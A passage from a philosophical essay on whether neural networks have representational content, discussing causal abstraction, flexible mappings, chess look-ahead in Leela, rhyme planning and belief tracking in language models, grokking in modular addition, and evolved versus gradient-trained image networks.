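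However, a different three-step method, in which the second variable is 1 whenever *x*₃ is at least as large as *x*₄, fits the damaged network perfectly. On that description, *q* is never wrong about the inputs, and the network uses a method that doesn't suit the task. This is the disjunction problem again, with *same-or-decreasing* in place of *dog-or-fox-at-dusk*. Requiring a causal model to fit the network more exactly leaves less room for the network to misrepresent its inputs.

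Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons for preferring the imperfect description. The larger system might treat the network's wrong answers as errors and tend to correct them, which would make the three-step method a kind of ideal that the network is moving towards. Or the three-step method might be simpler and so better for predicting the network's behaviour. The first reason fits networks trained by gradient descent well, since the loss was higher whenever the answer was wrong. The second depends more on the predictors' interests, so by itself it is weaker evidence that the content belongs to the network.

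### Any algorithm in any network

Philosophers have long worried that almost any physical system could count as carrying out almost any computation. In well-known versions of this argument, Hilary Putnam and John Searle matched the successive states of an ordinary object to the steps of a program. The usual reply, which causal abstraction makes precise, was that the object's states must also have the right causal relations, including relations that would have held in other circumstances.

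Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the demand isn't enough. If the mapping between activations and variables is unrestricted, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different activations and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

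The reason is similar to the problem with flexible probes. If every input leaves distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from them and compute *B*₁ and *B*₂. To "change" *B*₁, it substitutes other activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. All the interventions then have the right effects, but the mapping has carried out the algorithm's computation.

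Sutter and colleagues also tested this on language models. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". They measured how often the algorithm correctly predicted the model's output after an interchange intervention. With flexible mappings, this rate reached 100% even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, the rate for random networks exceeded 80% with flexible mappings.

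Geiger, Harding and Icard stress that the mappings in the proof are contrived and can be very hard to find in practice. This is only limited reassurance, because Sutter and colleagues found perfect mappings for random language models. A good intervention score therefore means little unless one also knows how flexible the mapping was allowed to be.

### Restricting the mapping

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, which treat a variable as a direction or a set of directions. This restriction makes sense because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can easily use anything that lies along a direction. The theorem also no longer applies when only linear mappings are allowed.

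But networks don't always store information linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small networks that remember a sequence of symbols using vectors whose direction encodes the symbol and whose size encodes its position. A purely linear method could miss such a state. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because researchers may overlook real representations if they use only linear mappings, but can find any algorithm they like if they use unrestricted ones.

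Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can join causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher was looking for. Two numbers are enough to see how this might happen. Suppose *a* is 1 when two faces are the same and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. Suppose *b* affects the output but is 0 for every pair of faces. Neither is a representation of sameness that the network uses. Now treat the direction in which *a* and *b* increase equally as the vehicle, and copy the position along it from a run with identical faces into a run with different ones:

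$$(a, b) = (0, 0) \;\rightarrow\; (0.5,\, 0.5)$$

The intervention has raised *b*, so the output may change as if the network had been using information about the faces. But only *a* carried that information, and the intervention itself connected it to *b*, the only one of the two that affected the output. *Parasite Features* adds that such a result doesn't disprove the original hypothesis, because the network might still represent the variable non-linearly.

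These objections apply less strongly to the Othello experiments. Sutter and colleagues chose their mappings to make the interventions succeed, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to predict the board state, without using the network's predicted moves. Nanda's group then added the same direction for a given square in many different game positions. They chose how large a change to make and at which layers, but these few choices could not have encoded the rules of Othello. The most natural explanation is that later layers were already using those directions.

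Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler mappings were enough to match the language models perfectly to the algorithm. This suggests measuring how complicated the mapping has to be, not only whether one exists. If a simple mapping works for the trained network and only a very complicated one works for an untrained network, training has probably built the relevant structure. There is still no obvious point at which a mapping becomes too complicated to count.

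### Generalisation to new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to reply that even if a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits, not every such algorithm explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict the network's behaviour in untested situations. Suppose a child succeeds with pairs of shapes and faces. If she has learned the three-step method, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed with arrows. If she fails, her internal state represented at most the sameness of faces, not sameness in general.

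The same test works for language models. Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) found that locating the causal variables inside a model helped predict how well it would do on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model had to determine whether a price lay between two others, and the altered versions included prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The model tended to succeed when it applied its existing method to the new input. A contrived mapping would be unlikely to help predict this, because a mapping that works like a lookup table gives no predictions for inputs outside the table.

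This seems the better reply because it can rule out bad mappings without assuming that all representations are linear. Shea had already argued in 2007 that we should attribute representations to a network only when they are central to how it generalises. The reply also links the experiments to training. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that predicting new behaviour requires knowing how a system learns, not just identifying representations by their present causal role.

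Historical theories of content have a further defence because they imply that a random network's states represent nothing, however well some mapping fits the network. A theory that relies only on present causal roles has to exclude the random network in some other way. But historical theories still need to restrict mappings for trained networks, where a contrived combination of activations has been through the same training as everything else. To show that training favoured a particular state for its effects, researchers first need a principled way to identify that state.

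## Evidence that networks represent situations that are not actual

A network's state can't be a simple response to a chess move that nobody makes, or to something a character in a story wrongly believes, because situations that aren't actual can't cause anything. States about such situations would therefore be good evidence that networks do more than track their inputs.

The same findings might have a deflationary explanation. The decoded state might be an early stage of producing the coming output, as a sprinter's crouch comes before a run without being about running. Or it might register something already in the input, such as the word that the next line of a poem has to rhyme with. In both cases, researchers could label the state "planned move" or "planned word" even though it only correlated with something actual. Any claim about counterfactual content has to explain the findings better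 than these alternatives do.

### A chess move two turns ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through lines of play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes a single position and gives every legal move a probability. Each of its 15 layers has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter the activations for one square at a time.

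Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solved and a smaller version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if we count each side's turn separately. When the network chooses the knight move, the rook is still on d4.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly different position, for example by removing a piece, that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both positions and copied the activations for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original. They measured the effect on the winning first move by its log odds, where *p* is the probability that Leela gives to that move:

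$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Changing the square where the third move would land, at layer 10, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The square where the first move lands and the square where the two positions differ naturally matter a great deal too. Among the remaining 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. A probe could also identify the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

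The network's output for this position doesn't include the third move, so the state can't simply be an early stage of that output. The state could still register something about the present board, perhaps that h4 is a good square for attacking the king. Jenner and colleagues ran a more specific test involving Leela's attention heads. Leela is a transformer, like most language models, and attention heads are the components of a transformer that move information between positions, which here are squares. In 78 of Leela's 360 heads, the connections closely follow the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook.

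In longer puzzles, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square, only in the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log odds of the winning first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The natural explanation is that the network works out what a piece, such as a rook, would do from a square the piece doesn't yet occupy.

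What a rook would do from h4 is itself a fact about the present position, since the position and the rules together determine which lines win. But this is equally true when a human plans a move, and explaining how the network finds the knight move still requires a state about the rook on h4.

### A winning line that the network does not play

Leela solved all of these puzzles, so the third move was usually one that it would go on to choose if the game continued, and the state might have correlated with that later output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked instead at puzzles where the network finds the winning move partway through its computation and then chooses a different one. They determined which move the network would choose at each layer by switching off what the later layers would have added. With otherwise similar selection criteria,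 they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

For unsolved puzzles, a probe could still decode the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The line also affected the output. In one puzzle, cutting a single connection that carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square reduced the final probability of the winning first move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

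The winning moves in these puzzles usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously forgotten. The late layers' bias toward safe play therefore seems to override a line that earlier layers have computed. This resembles a player considering a move and rejecting it, and it rules out the view that the state merely signals the coming move.

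Cruz (2025) found something similar in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines. Disrupting the square where the third move of one line would land often made the network more likely to start the other line. At most one of the two lines can be played, so at least one of the states that influence the choice concerns a future that will not happen.

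Cruz can't rule out that Leela relies on sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning, but the two aren't mutually exclusive. A learned pattern that includes the consequences of a piece being on a square it doesn't occupy may need a state with counterfactual content as much as a textbook search procedure would.

### The end of a line of verse

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used an auxiliary network, similar in purpose to a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activations into features. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

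Suppressing the "rabbit" features could change the whole line to "His hunger was a powerful habit". When the researchers inserted a feature for a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", the model often wrote a sensible line ending in that word. Across 25 poems, inserting "green" or "rabbit" produced the intended ending 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, possibly because their method missed some.

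The "rabbit" feature does more than register a word in the input, since "rabbit" isn't in the first line. It also does more than prepare the model to write "rabbit", because it affects the words that lead up to it. But a planned word that the model goes on to write is in the future, not counterfactual. When the line ends in "rabbit", the feature for "habit" is the better example of counterfactual content.

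In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for planning. If a model always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future outputs even though the model did no planning. They therefore require an internal state that causes the model to write a particular later word (forward planning) and also causes it to write earlier words that make the later one fit (backward planning).

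Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" if the word after it will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest was right on more than 80% of the examples that needed "an". Switching off features for the coming word made the correct "an" less likely. The deflationary explanation has some force here too, because the features might represent the person the sentence describes rather than a word the model is going to write.

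Longer-range planning was weaker. The largest Qwen-3 model rhymed about 60% of the time, and changing its rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The rest of the second line also changed, but the new wording did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old wording. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models planned forward but showed little backward planning in couplets.

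Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, which tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with, say, "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the activations at a single token. When they added it at the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

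Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the models to finish what was left. The models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and after steering toward a new rhyme, they tended to choose a word with that one. The researchers conclude that even models with 1 billion weights plan implicitly.

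However, the model has to rhyme with the last word of the first line, so changing that word's activations is much like changing the word in the prompt from "sick" to "pain". A model could then produce a suitable second line by repeatedly referring back to that word, without forming a plan. The line break is a better place to intervene because it has no sound of its own, and Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

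In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared decoding with intervention. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. This redirected up to 63% of completions in Gemma-3-27B, although with only five pairs of prompts the plausible range is 48% to 78%. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models took the rhyme from the first line's last word throughout, so they didn't use the "plan" that probes found at the line break.

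Even in the Gemma model, the state at the line break might only record how the first line ended. Ma and Rui's intervention changed the rhyme sound, which is already a property of a word in the input, so the features for particular words in Claude are better evidence of content about something absent. But those features come from a few examples in one proprietary model, and as Maar and colleagues point out, outsiders can't reproduce them.

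### What a character in a story believes

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote simple stories in which two characters each fill a container. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If neither can see what the other does, the right answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" is "coffee", and the right answer to the same question about the bottle is "unknown". The researchers mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct and tested each step of their explanation of how the model tracks beliefs on 80 pairs of stories.

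They propose that the model gives each character, object and drink a marker for whether it came first or second. At each mention of a drink, the model stores the markers of the character and object that go with it. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model finds the matching drink's marker, "second", and uses it to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call this a lookback because information near the end of the text points to an earlier place.

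To test the last step, they ran the model on a second story whose correct answer was "tea", the drink mentioned first in that story, and copied the activations at the final token into the run on the original story. Copying them at layer 56 or later changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which was not the correct answer to either question. This happened because those layers held a pointer to the first drink, which was beer in the original story.

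If the state were only an early stage of producing "tea", the model should have answered "tea", so a deflationary explanation that appeals only to the coming output fails. An explanation that appeals to the input is more plausible, because the state could mean *the drink mentioned first*. That content is about the order of words in the text and need not be about anyone's mind.

Prakash and colleagues also told the model who could see whom, for instance that Bob could see Carla but Carla could not see Bob. They found a further marker that linked the observer to the person observed, which let the model retrieve what the observer had seen. The model therefore seems to track who has access to which facts. They report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, a separate collection of stories.

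Tracking what a character can see is different from representing a false belief. In the classic Sally–Anne test, Sally misses a change, so her belief conflicts with reality. In the stories about drinks, a character who couldn't see the other container being filled has no belief about its contents, so the right answer is "unknown". The model can give that answer without representing a situation that the story treats as unreal.

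A clearer test would use a story in which Carla fills a cup with coffee and leaves, and Bob secretly replaces the coffee with tea. If the model has a state that represents what Carla believes, changing that state should change its answer about what Carla thinks is in the cup, but not its answer about what is really there.

### Sums in base 9

Researchers can also look for counterfactual reasoning in a model's answers alone. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) gave language models familiar tasks under changed rules, such as two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes one nine to carry and three left over. A model that answers 62 to the base-9 problem has probably followed its usual base-10 procedure.

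To check that a model had understood the base, the researchers also asked it which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 10 follows 8. To compare common bases with rare ones, they included bases 8 and 16, which people use fairly often, and bases 9 and 11, which people rarely use. Better results in the common bases would suggest that a model's accuracy depended on how often it had seen such sums.

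*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes each task as a function of an input and a set of assumptions about the world. The changed version of a task keeps the function and the input but replaces the default assumptions. According to the survey, GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 showed some abstract ability on 11 such tasks, but often relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer well. Those models are now more than three years old, and current models would probably do considerably better.

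A high score still wouldn't establish counterfactual content. The model might have seen enough base-9 sums to answer from memory, or it might apply a general method for any base. Neither requires it to represent a non-actual situation, because 27 + 35 = 63 is true in base 9. Asking the model how a chess opening would go if knights and bishops swapped places would be a better test, because that premise is false of actual chess.

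### Considering something without taking it to be so

A network could represent an alternative to the actual situation without representing it *as* an alternative. For example, it could have a state with the content *rook on h4* but no way of distinguishing a rook that might go there from one that is already there. It represents the move as an alternative only if the rest of the system treats that state differently from a state about the actual situation. Whether a network correctly answers what would follow from an alternative is also a separate question from whether it represents that alternative. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela represents a winning line but gives the wrong answer, while a model that has memorised some base-9 sums gives right answers without representing any alternative.

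Leela removes all illegal moves before calculating the probabilities, so its output would never show it trying to move a rook from h4 while the rook is still on d4, even if the network were confused about where the rook is. How the network uses the state is better evidence. Information about the rook on h4 makes the knight move to g6 more likely, as it should if the rook is only going to reach h4 later.

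The language models are harder to interpret. Hanna and Ameisen note that their planning features seem to represent just the word, not the word as planned. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues inserted is similar, since it normally responds to the word "green" in many contexts. Position may distinguish a planned word from a present one, since changing these features in Claude affected the rhyme only when the change was made at the line break, where no such word is present. If the content depends on position as well as the feature, the "rabbit" feature could mean something different at the line break than in the middle of a sentence.

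The representation might, for example, be an instruction to end the line with "rabbit". An instruction that hasn't been carried out isn't false, so it can concern something non-actual without error. But this kind of content may be very easy to have, since even Chalmers's thermostat would have it. The chess results suggest a more demanding kind, because the network seems to work out further consequences from the hypothetical position rather than merely steer towards it.

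### Content that never had an instance in training

Theories that derive content from information have difficulty with this case. During training, the state that the probe detects would usually have occurred when h4 was empty or held another piece, so on Dretske's account it could not have acquired the function of indicating that a rook was there. An informational theorist can reply that the state indicates that the present position is one in which a rook move to h4 would be strong later. This answer is reasonable, and it still gives the state content about a possibility.

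Teleosemantic theories can allow a state to represent something that doesn't exist, as when a honeybee dances about nectar that a storm has destroyed. But the bee has made a mistake, whereas a player who considers a move and rejects it has not. A theory needs to explain how a state can represent something non-actual and still perform its function.

Leela's training suggests an explanation. As Sandmann and colleagues describe, a search procedure explores many possible moves in each position of a practice game, following the more promising ones further. The network then learns to match how often the search tried each move. The feedback therefore depends on lines that the search explored but nobody played. A state that tracks such a line can lower the loss by helping to predict which moves the search tried most. Its function would be to help choose a good move now, which it can do even if the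 later moves are never played. It would fail at this if, for instance, the opponent had a better reply that made the line worthless.

On this account, the network's state in a forgotten puzzle is correct and its final choice is wrong. Sandmann and colleagues took the search used in Leela's training and ran it on these puzzles. On average, it devoted 93.1% of its attempts to the winning move. The positions most likely never occurred in training, but if they had, the training procedure would have applied a definite standard to them.

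Pre-training on text gives less direct support. The text contains only the word that somebody wrote, so the model gets no feedback on how a line ending in "habit" would have turned out. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this also weakens the pressure to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. With reinforcement learning on its own answers, it would have to. Maar and colleagues found that tuned models generally scored higher on planning than their untuned versions, though their comparison doesn't show which part of the tuning was responsible.

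No training history could include every situation a network might represent, so a theory also has to explain how new contents arise. The most promising answer is that networks recombine parts that training has already shaped. A bee's dance at an unfamiliar angle still indicates a direction, because the same rule relates every angle to a direction. Similarly, a network's states for a rook and for a square might each acquire a function through training on many positions, and together they could represent a rook on that square in a position that has never arisen. Structural theories can support a similar answer, since a map covers routes that nobody has taken.

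Jenner and colleagues' experiments fit this answer well. A rook head connects the same squares whether or not a rook is on one of them, so the network can apply what it has learned about rooks to a position that has not occurred. Cruz found that the head that carries information from the third move back to the first also does so from the fifth, and found weaker evidence that it does so from the seventh. In Othello-GPT, the later layers responded correctly even to boards that no legal game could reach, although in that case the researchers had created the states.

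The recombination is far from general. The head that Cruz studied matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, and much less in other kinds of puzzle. Hanna and Ameisen describe the planning abilities of language models as piecemeal, and Maar and colleagues found that Gemma2 9B uses different heads for rhymes and for answers to questions. A theory that relies on recombination should therefore assign counterfactual content only where experiments show that the parts keep their roles in new combinations. It also can't assign content that the network has no parts to represent. For example, a network trained only on ordinary chess may represent a rook on any square, but it would not have learned the moves of a piece that doesn't exist in the game.

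## Evidence from how representations form in training and in evolved networks

According to historical theories, a state's content depends on why the state persisted. Probes and interventions on a finished network can't establish this by themselves. Most of the relevant history is lost for animals, but a researcher can save a network's weights at every training step, go back to any of them, change the data and retrain. So if training gives states functions, the training record should be good evidence of what those functions are.

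### A network that learns clock arithmetic

One of the most complete records of this kind comes from a tiny network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 hours, on which 100 + 50 makes 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

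The trained network treats each number as an angle. It converts a number *a* into the cosine and sine of *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ is 2π*k*/113 and the frequency *k* is how many times the angle goes round the circle as *a* runs from 0 to 113. If *A* and *B* are the angles for the two numbers, the network then combines them with a school identity,

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

and a matching one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. With a single frequency, two wrong answers would score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Only the right answer gets the maximum score from all of them.

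Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. When they kept only the components of the output for these five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the corresponding directions from the hidden layer, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

Because they knew the final method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. Their "restricted loss" measures how well a version does with only the five frequencies, and their "excluded loss" measures how well it does on the training sums without those frequencies.

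| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

At first, the network memorises its training sums without using the five frequencies. In the second phase it gradually comes to rely on them, even for sums it has already memorised, so removing them harms its performance more and more. Its performance on unseen sums improves suddenly only when training removes the memorised answers, well after the general method has formed.

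The excluded loss is close to what a historical theory requires, because it shows how much the network's success in training depended on the five frequencies at each stage. A biologist would have to repeat the knockout experiment on every generation of ancestors to get the same information. But the excluded loss can't track a frequency that grew for a while and then disappeared, because Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by looking at the finished network.

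### Why the general method replaced the memorised one

Both methods gave the right answers to the training sums, so it isn't obvious why training should have favoured either. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the outcome to weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,|\theta|^2$$

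Here *θ* is the list of all the weights and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. The prediction loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right answers, which usually requires larger weights. A circuit (roughly, an internal mechanism that leads from input to output) is more efficient if it achieves the same confidence with smaller weights. Suppose memorising needs weights of total length 20 and the general method needs only 10. The penalties are then 200*α* and 50*α*, so training can lower the loss by strengthening the general circuit and letting the memorising one decay. Grokking happens because the efficient circuit is slower to learn. When Varma and colleagues simulated two circuits that developed at the same speed, the delay disappeared.

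The general circuit is more efficient only if there are enough data, because a memorising circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new example that the general one already gets right. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if they continued training it on a small enough part of its data. It did, and its performance on unseen examples collapsed, which they call "ungrokking". At a dataset size where the two circuits were about equally efficient, a network ended up with 83% accuracy on unseen examples.

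Training could have kept the general circuit both because it is efficient and because it carries information about the sum. The circuit is efficient because the same few circles serve every pair of numbers, and they can do so only because positions on them track the sum. If a new kind of heart pumped the same amount of blood with less energy, it might spread because it saved energy, but its function would still be to pump blood.

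### Rivals inside one network

The two circuits seem to form the kind of population that Garson's theory of function requires. Once the general circuit produces the right answers, little error remains, so training does little to maintain the memorised circuit against weight decay.

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found more direct evidence of competition. Their modular addition networks began with weak circular patterns at many frequencies, and only a few survived training. Frequencies with stronger initial signals and larger gradients were more likely to survive, and networks with larger embeddings kept more of them. The researchers described the changes well with linear differential equations, an approach inspired by the equations ecologists use for interacting species.

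This partly answers the worry that gradient descent has no rivals to select among because it builds each state gradually. In this case, faint versions of the rivals exist before training. But any random list of 113 numbers contains a little of almost every frequency, so counting these patterns as individuals in a population is partly a choice of description.

The competition between frequencies helps to explain which vehicle the network uses, but not the vehicle's content. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency only changes the order in which the same numbers go round the circle, so frequency 15 could carry the sum as well as frequency 14 does. The competition between the general circuit and the memorised one has more bearing on content, because those two circuits track different things.

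### Testing what a state was kept for

The same approach could test whether training kept D, the picture-sorter's number for dogs, because it tracked dogs or because it tracked lawns. Researchers could remove every photograph of a dog away from grass and retrain the network from the same starting weights. If D then responds to empty lawns, the removed photographs had made it track dogs in the original network.

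Researchers could also start from a saved version of the network in which D already exists, and continue training with labels that no longer depend on whether there is a dog. If D fades, its correlation with dogs probably maintained it. If D persists, either it was doing something else useful or nothing was removing it. The second possibility is plausible, since Ravichander and colleagues could still decode verb tense from networks trained on a task for which tense was not useful. The two experiments address different questions, because what first produced a state may not be what maintains it later.

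Retraining a large network many times is expensive, and influence functions offer an estimate without it. They approximate how some measurement *m* of the trained network would change if one example *z* had been missing from its *n* training examples:

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla m \cdot H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The last term is the gradient of the loss on the removed example, and *H* measures how the average gradient changes as the weights change. For example, the number that fits 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the least squared error is their average, 4. The formula estimates that removing the 10 would lower it by 1.5, and the true change is 2. The estimate is more accurate when the removed example is a smaller part of the data. To test a claim about function, we could define *m* as how strongly D responds to dogs multiplied by how strongly D affects the "dog" score.

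This method's formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which large networks usually don't reach. And if thousands of photographs support D, removing any one of them will make almost no difference, even though D depends on the group. Researchers would have to estimate the effect of removing whole groups of photographs, chosen by the information they contain.

Parts of this programme have been carried out. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions into deep learning in 2017, and in 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights. Both groups mainly traced a model's predictions, rather than particular internal states, back to training examples. Ungrokking tests the effect of removing training examples, but Varma and colleagues' theory concerns how many examples remain, not what information they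 contain. The CoinRun experiments changed the relevant information by moving the coin, but they measured the agents' behaviour, not which internal state training had kept. The evidence about places, truth and planned rhymes in language models comes almost entirely from networks that had already been trained. A convincing historical test of those states would have to combine a probe, an intervention and a controlled change to the training data, and outsiders rarely have access to the largest models' training data.

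Even a perfect test of this kind would leave some indeterminacy about what D represents, because removing the pictures of dogs also removes the pictures of a certain arrangement of snout and fur. The test could show that D wasn't kept for tracking lawns, but it wouldn't settle the dispute between Neander and Millikan over whether D is about dogs or about how they look.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

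If the way a state forms matters, comparing networks that reached the same behaviour by different routes should be informative. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image comes from a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. The site showed a user 15 images, the user picked one or more as parents, and an algorithm called NEAT made the next generation by mutating and recombining their networks. Users could publish an image for others to continue breeding. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

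Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and its picture looked identical. Because every input is a position in the picture, they could display each hidden neuron's activity as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the images from the hidden neurons were disorganised, with no symmetry before the output layer.

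Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In an evolved picture of an apple, changing a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the gradient-trained skull network, changing single weights distorted the picture in ways that made no sense and almost always broke its symmetry. They call the evolved networks' organisation "unified" and "factored", and the gradient-trained network's "fractured" and "entangled". They chose which examples to print but released all of them, and the contrast remained when they changed weights along random directions instead of one at a time.

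The mutations were blind, but people chose the parents, and people like symmetry and notice faces, so this is not a contrast between blind selection and gradient descent. The two networks also took very different paths. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th steps and looked like a face before they looked like a skull, so the skull inherited a structure that already worked for both sides. Gradient descent trained its network on the finished picture from the start, with a separate target for each of 65,536 pixels.

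An older experiment suggests that the path a search takes matters more than the search method. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards fixed target images from Picbreeder, without people selecting the images at each step. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that evolution towards a fixed goal also produces fractured representations. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with AI models that can interpret images. The skull network bred this way was much less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but its parts didn't correspond neatly to things like an opening mouth. This is only one network, and the models' choices presumably reflected some human taste learned in training.

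The networks also differed in architecture. NEAT starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection. When Kumar and colleagues ran gradient descent on the skull network's own sparse wiring, all three attempts got stuck. They therefore converted the evolved network into a layered one that does exactly the same calculation, and trained a network of that shape from random weights. This guaranteed that a tidy solution existed, but it also gave gradient descent many connections that the evolved network did not use. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to this kind of problem, but only within a narrow range of depths and patterns of connection. The skull network's fractured representation may therefore be due as much to dense connections as to gradient descent.

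A weight is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't represent anything about a particular pixel. Changing a single weight produces a slightly different network, and the winking skull is that network's output. This is good evidence about how easily further breeding or training could produce new faces. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studies such consequences by comparing pairs of networks with identical outputs, and finds that the factored ones retain old skills better. But to show that the network uses a state about the mouth, researchers would have to change an activation while leaving the weights alone.

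### Evolving a language model

Until recently, most researchers thought that evolutionary search was hopeless for networks with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to tune language models that had already gone through pre-training. At each step, their program makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies' answers. It then changes the original weights by

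$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

where *N* is 30, *α* sets the step size, *εᵢ* is the noise in copy *i*, and *Zᵢ* is how far that copy's score was above or below average. Noise that helped therefore counts in favour of a change, and noise that hurt counts against it. The copies always give their most probable answer, so the variation is in the weights, whereas reinforcement learning varies the answers. This is much closer to a population of competing variants than ordinary training is, though the program discards every copy and keeps only a weighted average of their noise.

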